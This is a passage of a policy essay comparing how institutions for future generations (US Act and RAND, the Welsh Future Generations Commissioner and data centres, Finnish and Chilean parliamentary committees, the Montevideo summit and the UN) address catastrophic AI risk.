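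Other researchers have since tried harder to estimate the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. The risks surely overlap, and the experts may have defined catastrophe more loosely than the Act does, but the calculation shows why RAND was wary of giving a figure. Still, Congress had asked for the experts' best guess, and a wide range with an explanation would have given legislators more to debate than no figure.

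AI also fits poorly with the planning the Act requires. Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent AI disasters, including human oversight, the ability to withdraw a faulty system and a pause in development. For response and recovery, they write that planning is "not applicable", since nobody knows what form the disaster would take. Like the general resilience the Lords committee wanted, planning could still help after an attack on infrastructure, though not after a permanent loss of control.

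### The Act since 2024

The first official report was due by 23 December 2023, but RAND did not publicise the study meant to inform it until the end of October 2024. The strategy and the exercise are harder for outsiders to follow because FEMA keeps some of its interagency plans off public systems for security reasons.

FEMA, which shares responsibility for the Act, has meanwhile lost much of its staff. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that over 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and took much institutional knowledge with them. FEMA also withdrew its strategic plan in 2025, and its future role is uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill in Congress and the final recommendations of President Trump's FEMA Review Council, issued in May 2026, would both shift more of the work to the states. States can store food and run shelters,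 but they are badly placed to judge a global risk.

New federal rules for AI developers may not fill the gap. In early 2025, RAND asked experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm from AI. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the experts grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions, and concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely in the near term.

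### An advocate or a duty

The two designs would handle the invented licensing case very differently. When the company applied to release its dangerous model, a commissioner could object publicly in the first week and ask the select committee to question the regulator. If the company planned to release the model's weights, the decision would be irreversible, and the commissioner is supposed to examine decisions of that kind. The regulator could still approve the release. Under the American Act, the application would not trigger any action. The second report is due in 2033, when the model would be long obsolete.

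A legal duty also names the officials who must do the work, and it doesn't depend on finding one unusually persuasive person. It involves departments that have money and staff, whereas a commissioner would have to ask them for help. But the officials who write the assessment also run the programmes it should criticise, and the Act doesn't make any independent person responsible for complaining if they do it late or badly.

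The two approaches work better together. New Zealand already requires long-term briefings, and the commissioner would have a reason to read them critically. In the United States, GAO could do part of this job, as its findings on FEMA illustrate. But an auditor is best at checking whether officials have done what they promised, and officials may not have promised anything about a new danger from AI.

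### Expertise and secret information

A small office might understand too little about AI, and have too little access to secret information, to be useful. Boyd and Wilson concede that any new agency would struggle to develop expertise across all of government. They want the commissioner to draw on specialist institutes abroad, send New Zealanders to work in them, and publish enough for outside experts to find mistakes. They accept that there are arguments for withholding highly sensitive details but say openness should be the rule, because a government that has announced a risk must either deal with it or defend accepting it.

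This is a good answer for volcanoes and pandemics, where universities hold much of the evidence. It is less convincing for AI, because developers hold the most important evidence and don't have to share it with a commissioner in Wellington. Foreign institutes can also close, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the three that Boyd and Wilson name, did in 2024.

The American experience suggests that size and access are less of an advantage than they seem. RAND had 19 authors and a government client with access to classified information, but it used only public, nonsensitive sources, and its project team lists two people for AI. A commissioner with a couple of good analysts could write a comparable review and update it every year.

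## Wales: a sustainability commissioner turns to AI

The commissioner that Boyd and Wilson designed is only a proposal, but Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016. Derek Walker succeeded Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, in March 2023 and runs an office of about 27 people. In November 2026 he asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance for them. He was worried about water, electricity and nearby residents, but did not ask what developers might build with the computers inside.

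### What the Act lets the commissioner do

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to work towards seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. They must also follow five ways of working: thinking long term, preventing problems, joining up their policies, working with others and involving the people their decisions affect.

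The Act now binds 55 bodies. The list in Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* includes the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator. Each body must set its own objectives to serve the Act's goals and report on them every year, but private companies have no such duties.

The commissioner mostly gives advice. He can help a public body apply the Act, encourage good practice and press bodies to work together. He can also advise anyone else whose plans might serve the goals, including an AI company if it asked for advice.

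His strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. He can examine what the body is doing to meet its objectives, whether it is succeeding, and whether it chose those objectives properly. He can demand any information he considers relevant, unless another law forbids the body to disclose it. The body must then take reasonable steps to follow his recommendations, but it may refuse if it has a good reason or prefers another course. He cannot halt a project, impose a fine or overrule a minister, and he cannot demand anything from a private developer. Because of these limits, Lord Bird's bill would have let its proposed commission go to the High Court.

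The office has completed two of these reviews. *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021) examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services, and the *Section 20 Review* examined how the Welsh Government applied the Act. The government wrote an improvement plan after the second review, and Walker's staff still check its progress. Both reviews concerned how organisations work, but Walker said in February 2026 that the next one would take on a policy that matters to the public. In November he launched a review of the move to renewable energy, which may be the one he meant.

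### One page in 2025

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, published the *Future Generations Report 2025* a year before the election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, so that parties could use it in their manifestos. The report contains 50 recommendations. Its findings on AI take up one page, in the chapter on the economy.

The commissioner found the Welsh public sector unprepared to use AI well or to manage its risks. Public bodies had not included AI in their well-being objectives, and nobody was coordinating its use. He cited better forecasts of extreme weather as a benefit. The dangers he listed included threats to privacy, carbon emissions from data centres, and automated decisions that discriminate against disabled people and ethnic minorities. In Recommendation 33, he asked the government to set up a commission on AI's impact on public services, workforce planning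 and digital infrastructure, and to set "a clear national direction" for using AI responsibly.

The Welsh Government answered "Not applicable", explaining that it had already formed a Strategic AI Advisory Group. It had also worked with the Workforce Partnership Council, where ministers meet unions and public employers, to write ethical guidelines for public bodies.

This answer was reasonable for public services but weak on infrastructure. Ethical guidelines can help a council decide how to use a chatbot, but they don't help anyone decide how many data centres Wales should host or where the electricity should come from. A commission could have studied both questions in 2025. About eighteen months later, when several large projects were already planned, Walker was asking for national guidance on the same subject.

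In February 2026 he told a Senedd committee that the government's reply to the report as a whole "could've been stronger", and that the responsible minister had agreed to look again at some of the answers.

### Food came first

At the same hearing, recorded in the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026), committee member Jane Dodds asked what the office had done on AI. Heledd Morgan, the director who leads on the subject, replied that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because the office had limited capacity and had chosen to focus on both food and AI. She said public bodies were keen to work on food, while other organisations were already busy with AI, so her team had concentrated on bringing people together.

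The government had set up an Office for AI, which Morgan said met the commissioner's request for a dedicated resource. Walker's staff sat on a leadership group for AI in the public sector and were trying to get the seven goals into guidance the Office was writing. Walker had also helped with an online course on AI for public servants.

These are useful things to do, but it is hard to judge how much the commissioner's office influenced them. The Welsh Government had its own reasons to want an Office for AI. In one written statement it called Wales "the perfect testbed for AI innovation" and welcomed new data centres. In another, it announced that it would absorb the Centre for Digital Public Services, Walker's main partner on AI, so that the centre's staff could work alongside the Office for AI. When Gregory listed the public-sector members of the government's expert AI group for the news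 site Wales247, the commissioner's office was not among them.

AI has slowly gained attention in the yearly reports of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) has a chapter on food and none on AI. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) names both as a "critical focus", but gives food five pages and AI three. Walker's summary of that year's work on his website describes progress on food in some detail and doesn't mention AI.

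The office's work on food also shows what it can achieve when it concentrates on an issue. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, the number of councils in a scheme to put Welsh vegetables in school meals rose from six to 18, and 15 councils were developing plans to secure their local food supply. The government also promised a national food strategy. These are the office's own claims, and other campaigners wanted the same things, but Walker can point to no similar results on AI before November 2026.

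### The call to pause data centres

By then Wales had become one of the main places in Britain where companies wanted to build data centres. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* gives figures from a briefing by the Senedd's researchers. Five projects in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey would add more than 1,400 megawatts of data centre capacity, about nine times what Wales had in 2024. The UK Government had named two areas of Wales as AI Growth Zones, where it wants faster construction. The southern zone alone could need over a gigawatt of electricity by the early 2030s, about 13% of Wales's generating capacity in 2024.

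The UK Government forecasts around £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs in the southern zone, and another 3,400 jobs in the north. Many of those jobs will end when construction finishes, because a completed data centre needs few staff.

The journalist Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reported Walker's call for a pause. Walker said that he welcomed responsible investment in AI, but that politicians had talked much more about the economic gains than about the strain on energy, water and neighbouring communities. He wanted nine safeguards, which come down to the following:

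- guidance on how the Act applies to AI infrastructure;
- published assessments of each project's effects on water, energy, land, wildlife, local infrastructure and equality;
- an estimate of the combined effect of all the projects on Wales's climate targets and resources;
- early involvement of local people;
- a plan that fits data centres together with renewable energy, the electricity grid and the needs of residents and public services;
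- measures to create skilled jobs, use local suppliers, share the benefits widely and reuse waste heat.

The estimate of combined effects is probably the most valuable. Planners usually judge one application at a time, so each of five data centres might look acceptable even if the grid could not supply all five. Somebody has to add up the effects before ministers approve the first few, and no developer has a reason to do it.

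Walker supported his case with a Beaufort Research poll, which found that 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources such as water and energy, with 29% very concerned and 37% fairly concerned. This doesn't show that most people want a pause, because the figure covers only concern about natural resources, and many of the same people might accept the effect on those resources in return for jobs. Elin, a 14-year-old who met Walker that week at her school in Caerleon, near Newport, supported the pause but saw it as a way to gain time for a better solution.

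The Welsh Government did not agree to a pause. It said it was already developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish the main principles before the end of the year. It said existing planning and environmental rules would protect communities until then. It also repeated the economic case and insisted that local people must share in the gains.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Walker wanted approvals to stop only until guidance was in place. If ministers publish a good policy quickly, the pause he asked for would have been short. The argument will continue if they publish only vague principles, and developers will submit more applications in the meantime.

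The charity CPRW backed the pause, Shipton reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*. Days later, on 2 December, the enterprise minister, Adam Price, announced that the government was discussing a data centre and energy park with a private investor. The site is a former opencast mine at Nant Helen, where ministers had already put more than £70 million into a railway testing centre that failed to attract enough private money. In Cardiff, ministers have taken over the decision on a disputed data centre at Llanrumney, which council planners had recommended approving. That case will be an early test of whether Walker's objections influence ministers.

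### The risks the office has not discussed

So far, Walker and his staff have treated AI mainly as a user of resources, a tool for public services and a threat to fairness and jobs. The AI findings in the 2025 report do not discuss people losing control of an AI system, criminals using one to make a weapon, or human extinction. Neither does the office's evidence to the Senedd in February 2026, nor Walker's case for the pause in November.

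Walker came closest to giving a reason when he said that Wales "cannot determine the global direction of AI". Wales cannot determine the global climate either, but the office has worked on climate change for ten years, partly by preparing for damage that Wales cannot prevent. Only half of the Public Services Boards, which bring together the public bodies in each area, had a climate risk assessment before Walker recommended one in 2025. All now have one or are working on it.

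He could use the same method for some extreme AI risks. The boards are about to begin their next five-yearly assessments of local well-being, and he could advise them to ask how hospitals and water supplies would cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack. That would require no new law and little technical knowledge of AI, but it would not help against a permanent loss of control over AI.

The Act also requires Welsh ministers to publish a report on future trends within a year of each Senedd election, so the next is due by May 2027. A chapter on catastrophic risk would fit easily into that report. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) says that Walker's team contributes to the report through Hwb Dyfodol, a network of over 90 members that the team set up to teach public servants foresight.

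Public bodies show little interest in the subject, though. The office analysed their objectives and found that only 3.4% focused on being globally responsible, the goal that would most naturally cover a worldwide catastrophe. About 15% of their planned steps were long-term, and the long-term objectives mostly concerned climate change, a danger they already knew about.

### The office against the five tests

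The mandate is very broad. Walker told the Senedd committee that "everything is in scope", and AI is clearly within his remit when a public body uses it, buys it or approves the data centres that run it. A dangerous model with no connection to a Welsh public body is harder to bring within that remit. He could speak about it as a guardian of future generations, but he would have nothing to review under his formal powers.

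The office is weak on AI expertise. None of the 27 people on the staff list in the 2025 report has AI in their job title, and one policy lead covers climate, nature, the economy and food. That may be enough for planning policy, where the office can use figures on water and electricity from regulators and universities, but it is far from enough to evaluate a frontier model, or even to tell whether someone else has evaluated it well.

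The Act gives the office modest powers, but publicity can add to them. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled a motorway around Newport after the government had spent over £100 million on it, even though the public inquiry's inspector had found the scheme to be in the public interest. Emily Price quotes Walker in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* crediting the Act with helping to protect the wetlands on the route. Drakeford cited irreversible harm to wildlife, but the estimated cost had also passed £1.6 billion, and he might have cancelled the road without the Act. The case shows that long-term arguments can prevail over a large construction project when the minister in charge is willing to listen.

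The more routine evidence of influence is thin. Walker told the committee that his office had given 825 pieces of advice in nine months, while his summary of the full year gives a figure of 492 occasions. The two figures presumably measure different things, and neither shows what anyone did with the advice.

The timetable for formal recommendations is slow because the Act ties the commissioner's main report to Senedd elections, with a deadline one year before polling day. The cycle was five years, but Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'* notes that the Senedd is moving to four-year terms, so the next report should appear by May 2029. Anything Walker wrote about frontier AI in 2025 would be badly out of date by then. He can comment between reports, as he did in November, but public bodies then have no recommendations to respond to.

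On extreme risk, the office most clearly fails the test of reach. The Government of Wales Act 2006, which divides powers between Cardiff and London, does not mention AI by name, but it reserves many of the relevant subjects to Westminster, including national security, defence, data protection, product safety, internet services and most employment law. A law to license or inspect frontier models would therefore almost certainly have to come from Westminster. The Senedd controls health, education, local government and most planning decisions, which is why the office's AI work has moved towards public services and buildings.

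In the hypothetical licensing case, the regulator would be a UK body that the Welsh Act does not cover. Walker could write to it during the 60 days, as any citizen could, and his press office could publicise his views. Refusing planning permission for a data centre would also do little, because the developer could train the model elsewhere. Planning conditions must relate to land use, so ministers could limit how much water a site takes but would struggle to control which models a company trains there.

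Public purchasing gives Wales a little more influence over developers. A recent law will require companies that supply the Welsh public sector to align with the Act's goals. Health boards and councils could require evidence of safety before buying an AI system. The office already knows procurement well from its first review. But Wales has only about three million people, and a large American developer could afford to lose the Welsh public sector as a customer.

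The office speaks independently, but ministers appoint the commissioner and control the funding. The Act requires them only to consult the Senedd first. Walker submits an estimate of what he needs, often after ministers have drafted their budget, and receives the standard increase of 2%. He still learns his budget one year at a time, although his job involves telling others to plan for decades.

He can raise money elsewhere, and the office has brought in £2.9 million over nine years, or about £320,000 a year. Most of it comes from sponsors of a leadership course for young people, including a building society that pays £40,000 a year. Mick Antoniw, a committee member, asked whether the course distracted the office from its core work, and Walker said it didn't. The sums are small, but a commissioner who needed AI specialists might look for sponsors in the technology industry, which would create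 a worse conflict of interest than a building society does.

The office has at least survived a change of government. Labour, which passed the Act, lost power in May 2026 to Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. This was an easy test, since Plaid had voted with Labour a year earlier to defeat an attempt to revive the motorway. Israel and Hungary dismantled their offices under less favourable conditions.

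### Should the office do more?

There is a good case for leaving the office mostly as it is. A data centre approved this year may draw on the same rivers and power lines for decades, so children in Newport will live with the consequences. Those effects are nearly certain, people with ordinary training can measure them, and Welsh ministers can change them. A commissioner can also ask what AI will do to jobs in councils and hospitals, and help those employers retrain their staff. An office that spent its time on extinction would have less to say about these issues, and no power over the companies involved.

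The office might also lose the goodwill it depends on. In a survey of people who already had some contact with the office, 86% had a positive impression of Walker and his team. Some of them might think less of a Welsh official who told Californian AI companies what to do about superintelligence.

The first objection is that if AI has even a small chance of killing most people or permanently taking control from them, that matters more to future generations than the water supply in Bridgend. A guardian of future generations who discusses AI only in terms of water, electricity and jobs may lead the public to think those are the main things at stake. Ministers could then meet all nine of the commissioner's safeguards and believe they had dealt with AI on behalf of future generations.

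The pause might do less for the environment than it seems to. If Wales turns a data centre away, Welsh rivers benefit, but the same computers will probably run in another country. Global emissions could rise or fall depending on how that country makes its electricity. A pause protects the climate only if it leads to better data centres or fewer of them overall, and a small country can do more to improve data centres than to reduce their total number.

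Walker seems right to concentrate on decisions that Welsh bodies make, but wrong to leave out catastrophic misuse. Hospitals, councils and water companies would have to deal with the results of an AI-assisted attack, and helping public services prepare for trouble is already his job. On loss of control over AI, he could say publicly that the danger exists and that Westminster should deal with it, but a larger role would need staff he doesn't have and powers that the Senedd probably cannot give him.

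At the February hearing, Walker proposed that the Senedd create a standing committee for the future, like Finland's, to check how the government applies the Act. After the May election he repeated the proposal and also asked for a cross-party group on future generations, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Think 100 Years Ahead Not 100 Days*. A committee could question ministers in public about data centres, and its members could vote on the laws and budgets that Walker can only advise on.

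## Parliamentary committees for the future and their work on AI

Walker wants Wales to have a committee modelled on Finland's, which has worked on technology as well as climate. The Finnish committee questioned a language model in 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT came out. In Chile, a Senate committee on future challenges worked on a constitutional amendment about brain data, and in October 2026 it approved the outline of a law on AI. The work of these two committees is evidence that institutions for future generations can deal with more than the environment, but it is much weaker evidence that they could prevent a catastrophe.

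### Finland: questions for a language model

The Finnish government sends parliament a report on the future once each parliamentary term. The Committee for the Future questions experts about it and replies with its own report, which the whole parliament debates. The committee also assesses technological development, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026). It does not normally handle bills, so it can study almost anything but has to persuade others to legislate.

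In spring 2021 the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future was preparing a statement on the EU's use of foresight, and wanted to know whether AI could supply arguments as a human expert would. Its advisers set up GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, as two characters called Muskie and Saara. Members asked them questions aloud and then in a typed chat, mostly about poverty, unemployment, education and the UN's development goals. The chairman, Joakim Strand, called the hearing one of the most interesting meetings ever, according to the Parliament's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021).

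The members ended by discussing AI as an opportunity and a threat, but they could not have learned much about the threat from the hearing, because a model's fluent answer about poverty doesn't show whether it could help someone attack a power station. The hearing was still useful because it let politicians see how convincing machine-written text had become at a time when few of them had tried such models.

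The committee also ran a project on "discursive AI" from April to December 2021. It covered deepfakes and AI systems that pose as people on social media, according to *The status and uses of discursive AI*, a page from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies. *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki et al., 2022), a book written for the committee, surveys present and future uses of AI. It ends with the threats and opportunities of AI and the full text of the conversations with GPT-3, according to EPTA's *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022).

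More recently the committee has returned to AI as a tool. In February 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (Suominen, 2025) advised it on using AI to study the future. That year the committee also published a report on social media and children's digital lives, which it reissued as an audiobook in October 2026 to reach more people. Lotta Hamari, who chairs the group behind the report, said parliament publishes a lot of good material that often gets little attention. The same may be true of its work on AI.

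The government's latest report on the future gave the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future an opening to discuss worse outcomes. Officials had described four possible worlds in 2045, including one in which technology giants dominate. The committee heard 58 experts, and "the threats and opportunities of AI" was one of seven themes it chose for hearings in spring 2026. *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026) lists an expert from the food industry's federation but nobody from an AI developer. Sixteen other committees could comment, and seven did. The employment committee wrote mainly about AI at work, while the committees for communications and for intelligence oversight did not comment.

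Many of the experts criticized the government for giving no probabilities and for not separating likely developments from unlikely ones that would have enormous effects. It had added some "wild cards", such as the break-up of Russia or a collapse of satellite networks, but had not worked out how they would change the four scenarios. The committee agreed that officials should estimate likelihood and impact more systematically. This is good advice, although RAND's researchers, with a much larger team, declined to give a figure for an AI catastrophe.

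Anna Kontula, who chairs the committee, presented its conclusions to parliament on 27 May. According to the Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), she said that AI could increase inequality, unsettle the labour market and enable hostile influence, and that preparation was urgent. These harms are serious but are not catastrophes in the sense used here. The committee also asked for stronger food security and continuity of critical services, which is similar to the general resilience the Lords committee wanted for Britain.

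Its vice-chair, Harakka, came closer to addressing loss of control in a speech on 30 September, when he asked who would be responsible if an AI system escaped its overseer (Harakka 2026, *SDP:n Harakka*). However, he was speaking for the Social Democrats, and his main concern was who would pay for the damage.

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo replied to the committee in person at the debate in May. He supported its proposal to finish the long analysis before each election, so that parties could use it when they negotiate a coalition. This change may do more for AI policy than another book, because those negotiations produce the government's programme. He was more cautious about a proposed law on responsibility towards future generations, which he called at least worth investigating. All the party groups on the committee are drafting such a law together.

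### Chile: a committee that votes on bills

Chile's Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation is an ordinary legislative committee. Its five senators review bills on science and technology before the full Senate votes.

In October 2020, five Chilean senators proposed a constitutional amendment to protect people's minds from technologies that can read or influence the brain. They had come across the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste through the Congreso del Futuro, a series of public lectures by scientists. Yuste and his colleagues wanted new human rights, including mental privacy and free will. The senators argued that law assumes people act freely, so it would need rebuilding if a device could control what they do. They pointed to Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which had shown a pig with a wireless brain implant that August. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's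 *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) reproduces their proposal.

The committee's role was to examine the text and report on it to the Senate, first at the start and again after senators had proposed changes. Both houses of Congress had to approve the amendment, which took effect in October 2021, about a year after the senators introduced it. Of the cases so far, this is the best example of legislators acting on a technology before it had done much harm.

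Legislators agreed on a principle within a year, but after nearly three years they had not agreed on detailed rules for putting it into practice. The senators had introduced a companion bill on brain rights and research into brain technology on the same day as the reform, and *Documento de Trabajo Neuroderechos Nro. 5 2021* (2021) describes it as going to the same committee. The bill was still pending when Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri criticised the reform in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, some time after August 2023.

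The AI bill has also moved slowly. Etcheverry (2024), then science minister, reports that the Senate set up a working group of more than 100 specialists and that the lower house heard about 100 experts over eight months. Her government drew on both for the bill that President Gabriel Boric sent to Congress in 2024. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025) confirms that the bill incorporates the Senate committee's work. The committee therefore influenced the bill first through study, and could vote on it only once the text arrived from the lower house.

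The bill follows the European Union in placing more duties on the people who make or use AI systems that can do more harm. It would ban social scoring and harmful manipulation, and set strict limits on AI in education, employment, health care and policing. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* adds that a new authority would audit high-risk systems and could impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units. That is roughly $1.5 million, a very small sum for a leading AI developer. The uses that the Senate singled out are also very different from a model helping someone make a pathogen.

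After Boric left office, the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, told the committee that she would replace the bill with one inspired by Japan and Singapore. Penalties would follow "concrete harm, not theoretical risk" (Diario Financiero, *Gobierno ingresará proyecto para sustituir la propuesta de regulación a los sistemas*). This could work for a recruitment program that discriminates, because a court can examine the damage and punish the company, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic, because no fine could undo the deaths. Lincolao also proposed audits and compulsory insurance, which would apply before any harm occurred, although the insurance would be as hard to price as John and MacAskill's premium.

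Her ministry had promised the new text by the end of September 2026 and missed the date. On 26 October the committee went ahead without it and unanimously approved Boric's version in general, meaning that its members agreed there should be a law but have yet to settle the articles. They proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry to submit its own version by then. *Propuesta que regula la IA avanza a su debate en sala* (Mora, 2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was ready for the full Senate. *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) warned against mistaking the vote for a finished law. The warning is fair because the government's amendments could still replace most of the text.

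Lithuania's Committee for the Future has a smaller legislative role. In September 2026 it considered the bills that put the EU's AI Act into effect in Lithuania, approved them in principle and sent its suggested changes to the economy committee, which was in charge of the bills. Seimas' *Ateities komitetas* (2026) lists the committee's priorities as legal clarity, resilient infrastructure and the national interest.

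### The Montevideo summit

These committees held their first world summit in Helsinki in 2022. There, the technology specialist Risto Linturi used GPT-3 to write a speech, a second AI product to illustrate it and a third to animate a talking head that delivered it. He explained to the delegates how he had done this in *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration* (Linturi, 2022).

The second summit, in Montevideo from 25 to 27 September 2023, was about AI and democracy. Uruguay's parliament organised it with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of parliaments. The IPU invited members of existing committees and politicians thinking of setting one up (IPU, 2023). More than 300 politicians, experts and officials came from 70 parliaments, according to the IPU's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), and staff of leading AI developers also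 took part. The Millennium Project's *Mini Trip Report* (2023) counts national delegations from over 50 countries, which may be a stricter measure.

The delegates went much further on advanced AI than the Finnish or Chilean committees have. They declared that AI might become able to solve new problems by itself in ways beyond human ability, and that many experts thought this possible within five years. They called such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked parliaments to consider rules for it before it existed. They also asked parliaments to work with the UN on a convention on AI, and to consider permanent committees for the future with enough money and a proper mandate.

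The organisers probably influenced the emphasis on AGI. Lydia Garrido, a key organiser of the summit, chaired the Uruguayan branch of the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers. In its account of the trip, the network wrote that regulating the move to AGI could be the hardest challenge humanity has ever faced. The declaration is milder and does not mention extinction or catastrophe. Most of its specific concerns are about surveillance, privacy, deepfakes and discrimination.

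The declaration does not bind any parliament. The delegates promised to encourage new committees "wherever possible" and agreed to hold summits at least once a year, and Chile offered to host the next one. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, and three years later the UN Secretary-General was still calling for a common framework on AI risk. Chile's bill is a better guide to what politicians do after a summit. Vlado Mirosevic, a Chilean deputy, was in Montevideo, but in 2026 senators emphasised the bill's protections for job applicants, patients and people under surveillance.

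### What politicians gain and lose as members

The table applies the five tests to the committees in Finland and Chile and to the Montevideo summit.

| Test | Finland | Chile | Montevideo summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Long-term change, including technology | Science and technology bills | AI and democracy |
| Expertise | Two staff and many outside experts | Advice from over 100 specialists | Invited experts and AI company staff |
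| Powers | Can report and propose resolutions | Can amend bills and vote on them | None |
| Reach | Mainly the Finnish government | Companies domiciled in Chile, if the bill passes | Any parliament that chooses to listen |
| Independence | Free of ministers but not of parties | The same, though ministers can delay its work | Depends on host parliaments and the IPU |

The largest advantage of having politicians as members is that they can vote. When Lincolao's text did not arrive, Chile's senators moved the old bill forward themselves, whereas Walker, who has no vote, could only have written to her. Lord Moylan's complaint that guardians of the future override democracy also applies less to elected members, because voters can remove them. As Jones and colleagues argued, cross-party membership has also helped the Finnish committee last.

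Kontula and Harakka both belong to opposition parties, which helps explain why they can criticise the government's report freely, but they need votes from the governing parties to get anything passed. A member of a governing party has more influence over ministers but less freedom to embarrass them in public. A commissioner with secure funding and a fixed term would not face this trade-off.

Politicians also have little time. When the Finnish committee was examining the report on the future on 25 February 2026, only four members answered the roll call and the meeting lacked a quorum. Ten attended at least part of it, according to the minutes (Finnish Parliament, Committee for the Future, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp*, 2026). An election can also remove the members who have learned the most. People chosen by lot for a futures assembly would have far more time to study, though they could only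 advise. A commissioner can spend years on a subject and can hire an AI analyst if the budget allows.

A committee also does little to change the incentives that make governments short-sighted. Kontula told parliament that today's small matters tend to bury tomorrow's large ones. Members of her committee face the same voters as other members of parliament, so they have good electoral reasons to discuss AI's effects on jobs and children, but few to discuss an unlikely catastrophe.

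In the hypothetical licensing case, neither committee could do much once the 60 days had started. Finnish members could question the responsible minister and publicise the danger, but could not demand the company's test results. Chile's senators could not decide the application either, but they could act earlier by drafting and voting for a licensing bill that required safety tests, gave a regulator access to the model and let the regulator refuse a release. The bill would still need a majority in both houses. Most of the other bodies discussed so far could only recommend such a law.

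## The United Nations and the European Union: separate tracks for future generations and AI

The politicians who met in Montevideo wanted parliaments to work with the UN on a convention on AI. By then the UN was already discussing AI and future generations in separate negotiations. Its member states have set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, but they have refused to pay for an envoy for future generations. The European Union also handles the two subjects separately, and its AI regulator has powers over foreign developers that no future-generations body has.

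### One report, several tracks

The UN's work on future generations and AI started out together. In September 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming international cooperation. He wrote that humanity had gained the power to cause its own extinction when it built nuclear weapons, and that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals had added to the danger. He wanted a better definition of existential risk but did not want governments to wait for one before acting. According to IISD's *Secretary-General Unveils Vision for Future-Oriented UN*, he also described young people and future generations as "barely represented" in global decisions, and planned to appoint a special envoy.

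Within days, the longtermists finm and ab (2021) wrote in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a post for the effective altruism movement, that the UN was using longtermist language and seemed to have "unexpectedly strong interest" in their subject.

They were right about the language, but Guterres's proposals were more cautious. He suggested a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform, which would bring together governments, companies and experts once a crisis became large enough, and shut down afterwards. He wanted it to work for any kind of crisis, including technological developments "gone awry". The platform has the same weakness as the general resilience that the Lords committee favoured in Britain, because it would start work after the disaster had begun.

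Guterres discussed AI regulation separately, in the part of the report about the internet. He proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on shared principles for digital technology that could also promote rules for AI. He also suggested a Summit of the Future with separate tracks for digital technology, major risks and future generations. These tracks were a sensible way to organise diplomats, but AI belonged in all three and ended up mainly in the digital one, alongside internet access and misleading content.

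### What the advocates asked for

*Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed request for a declaration. Thomas Hale, a professor of public policy at Oxford, wrote it with Finlay Moorhouse and Toby Ord, also at Oxford, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who runs the American think tank New America. Ord had not proposed a guardian for future people in *Future Proof*, but in this paper he and his colleagues wanted one at the UN.

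They advised governments to keep the declaration short and resist pressure to add more causes. They said it should cover only issues where today's choices have large effects that last far into the future and that people can control. They settled on four: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development.

Hale and colleagues named AI and synthetic biology as the technologies of most concern. They wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, to collect evidence on new technologies. They pointed out that the treaty against biological weapons had a yearly budget comparable to that of a single fast-food restaurant.

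They wanted the declaration to include unlikely existential risks. People wear seat belts even though any one journey will almost certainly be safe, and small risks add up over time. A danger with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has nearly a 10% chance of happening within a century. They also argued, in response to skeptics, that their proposals did not require knowing what future generations will want, because protecting people's chance to exist and to choose for themselves is compatible with almost any set of values.

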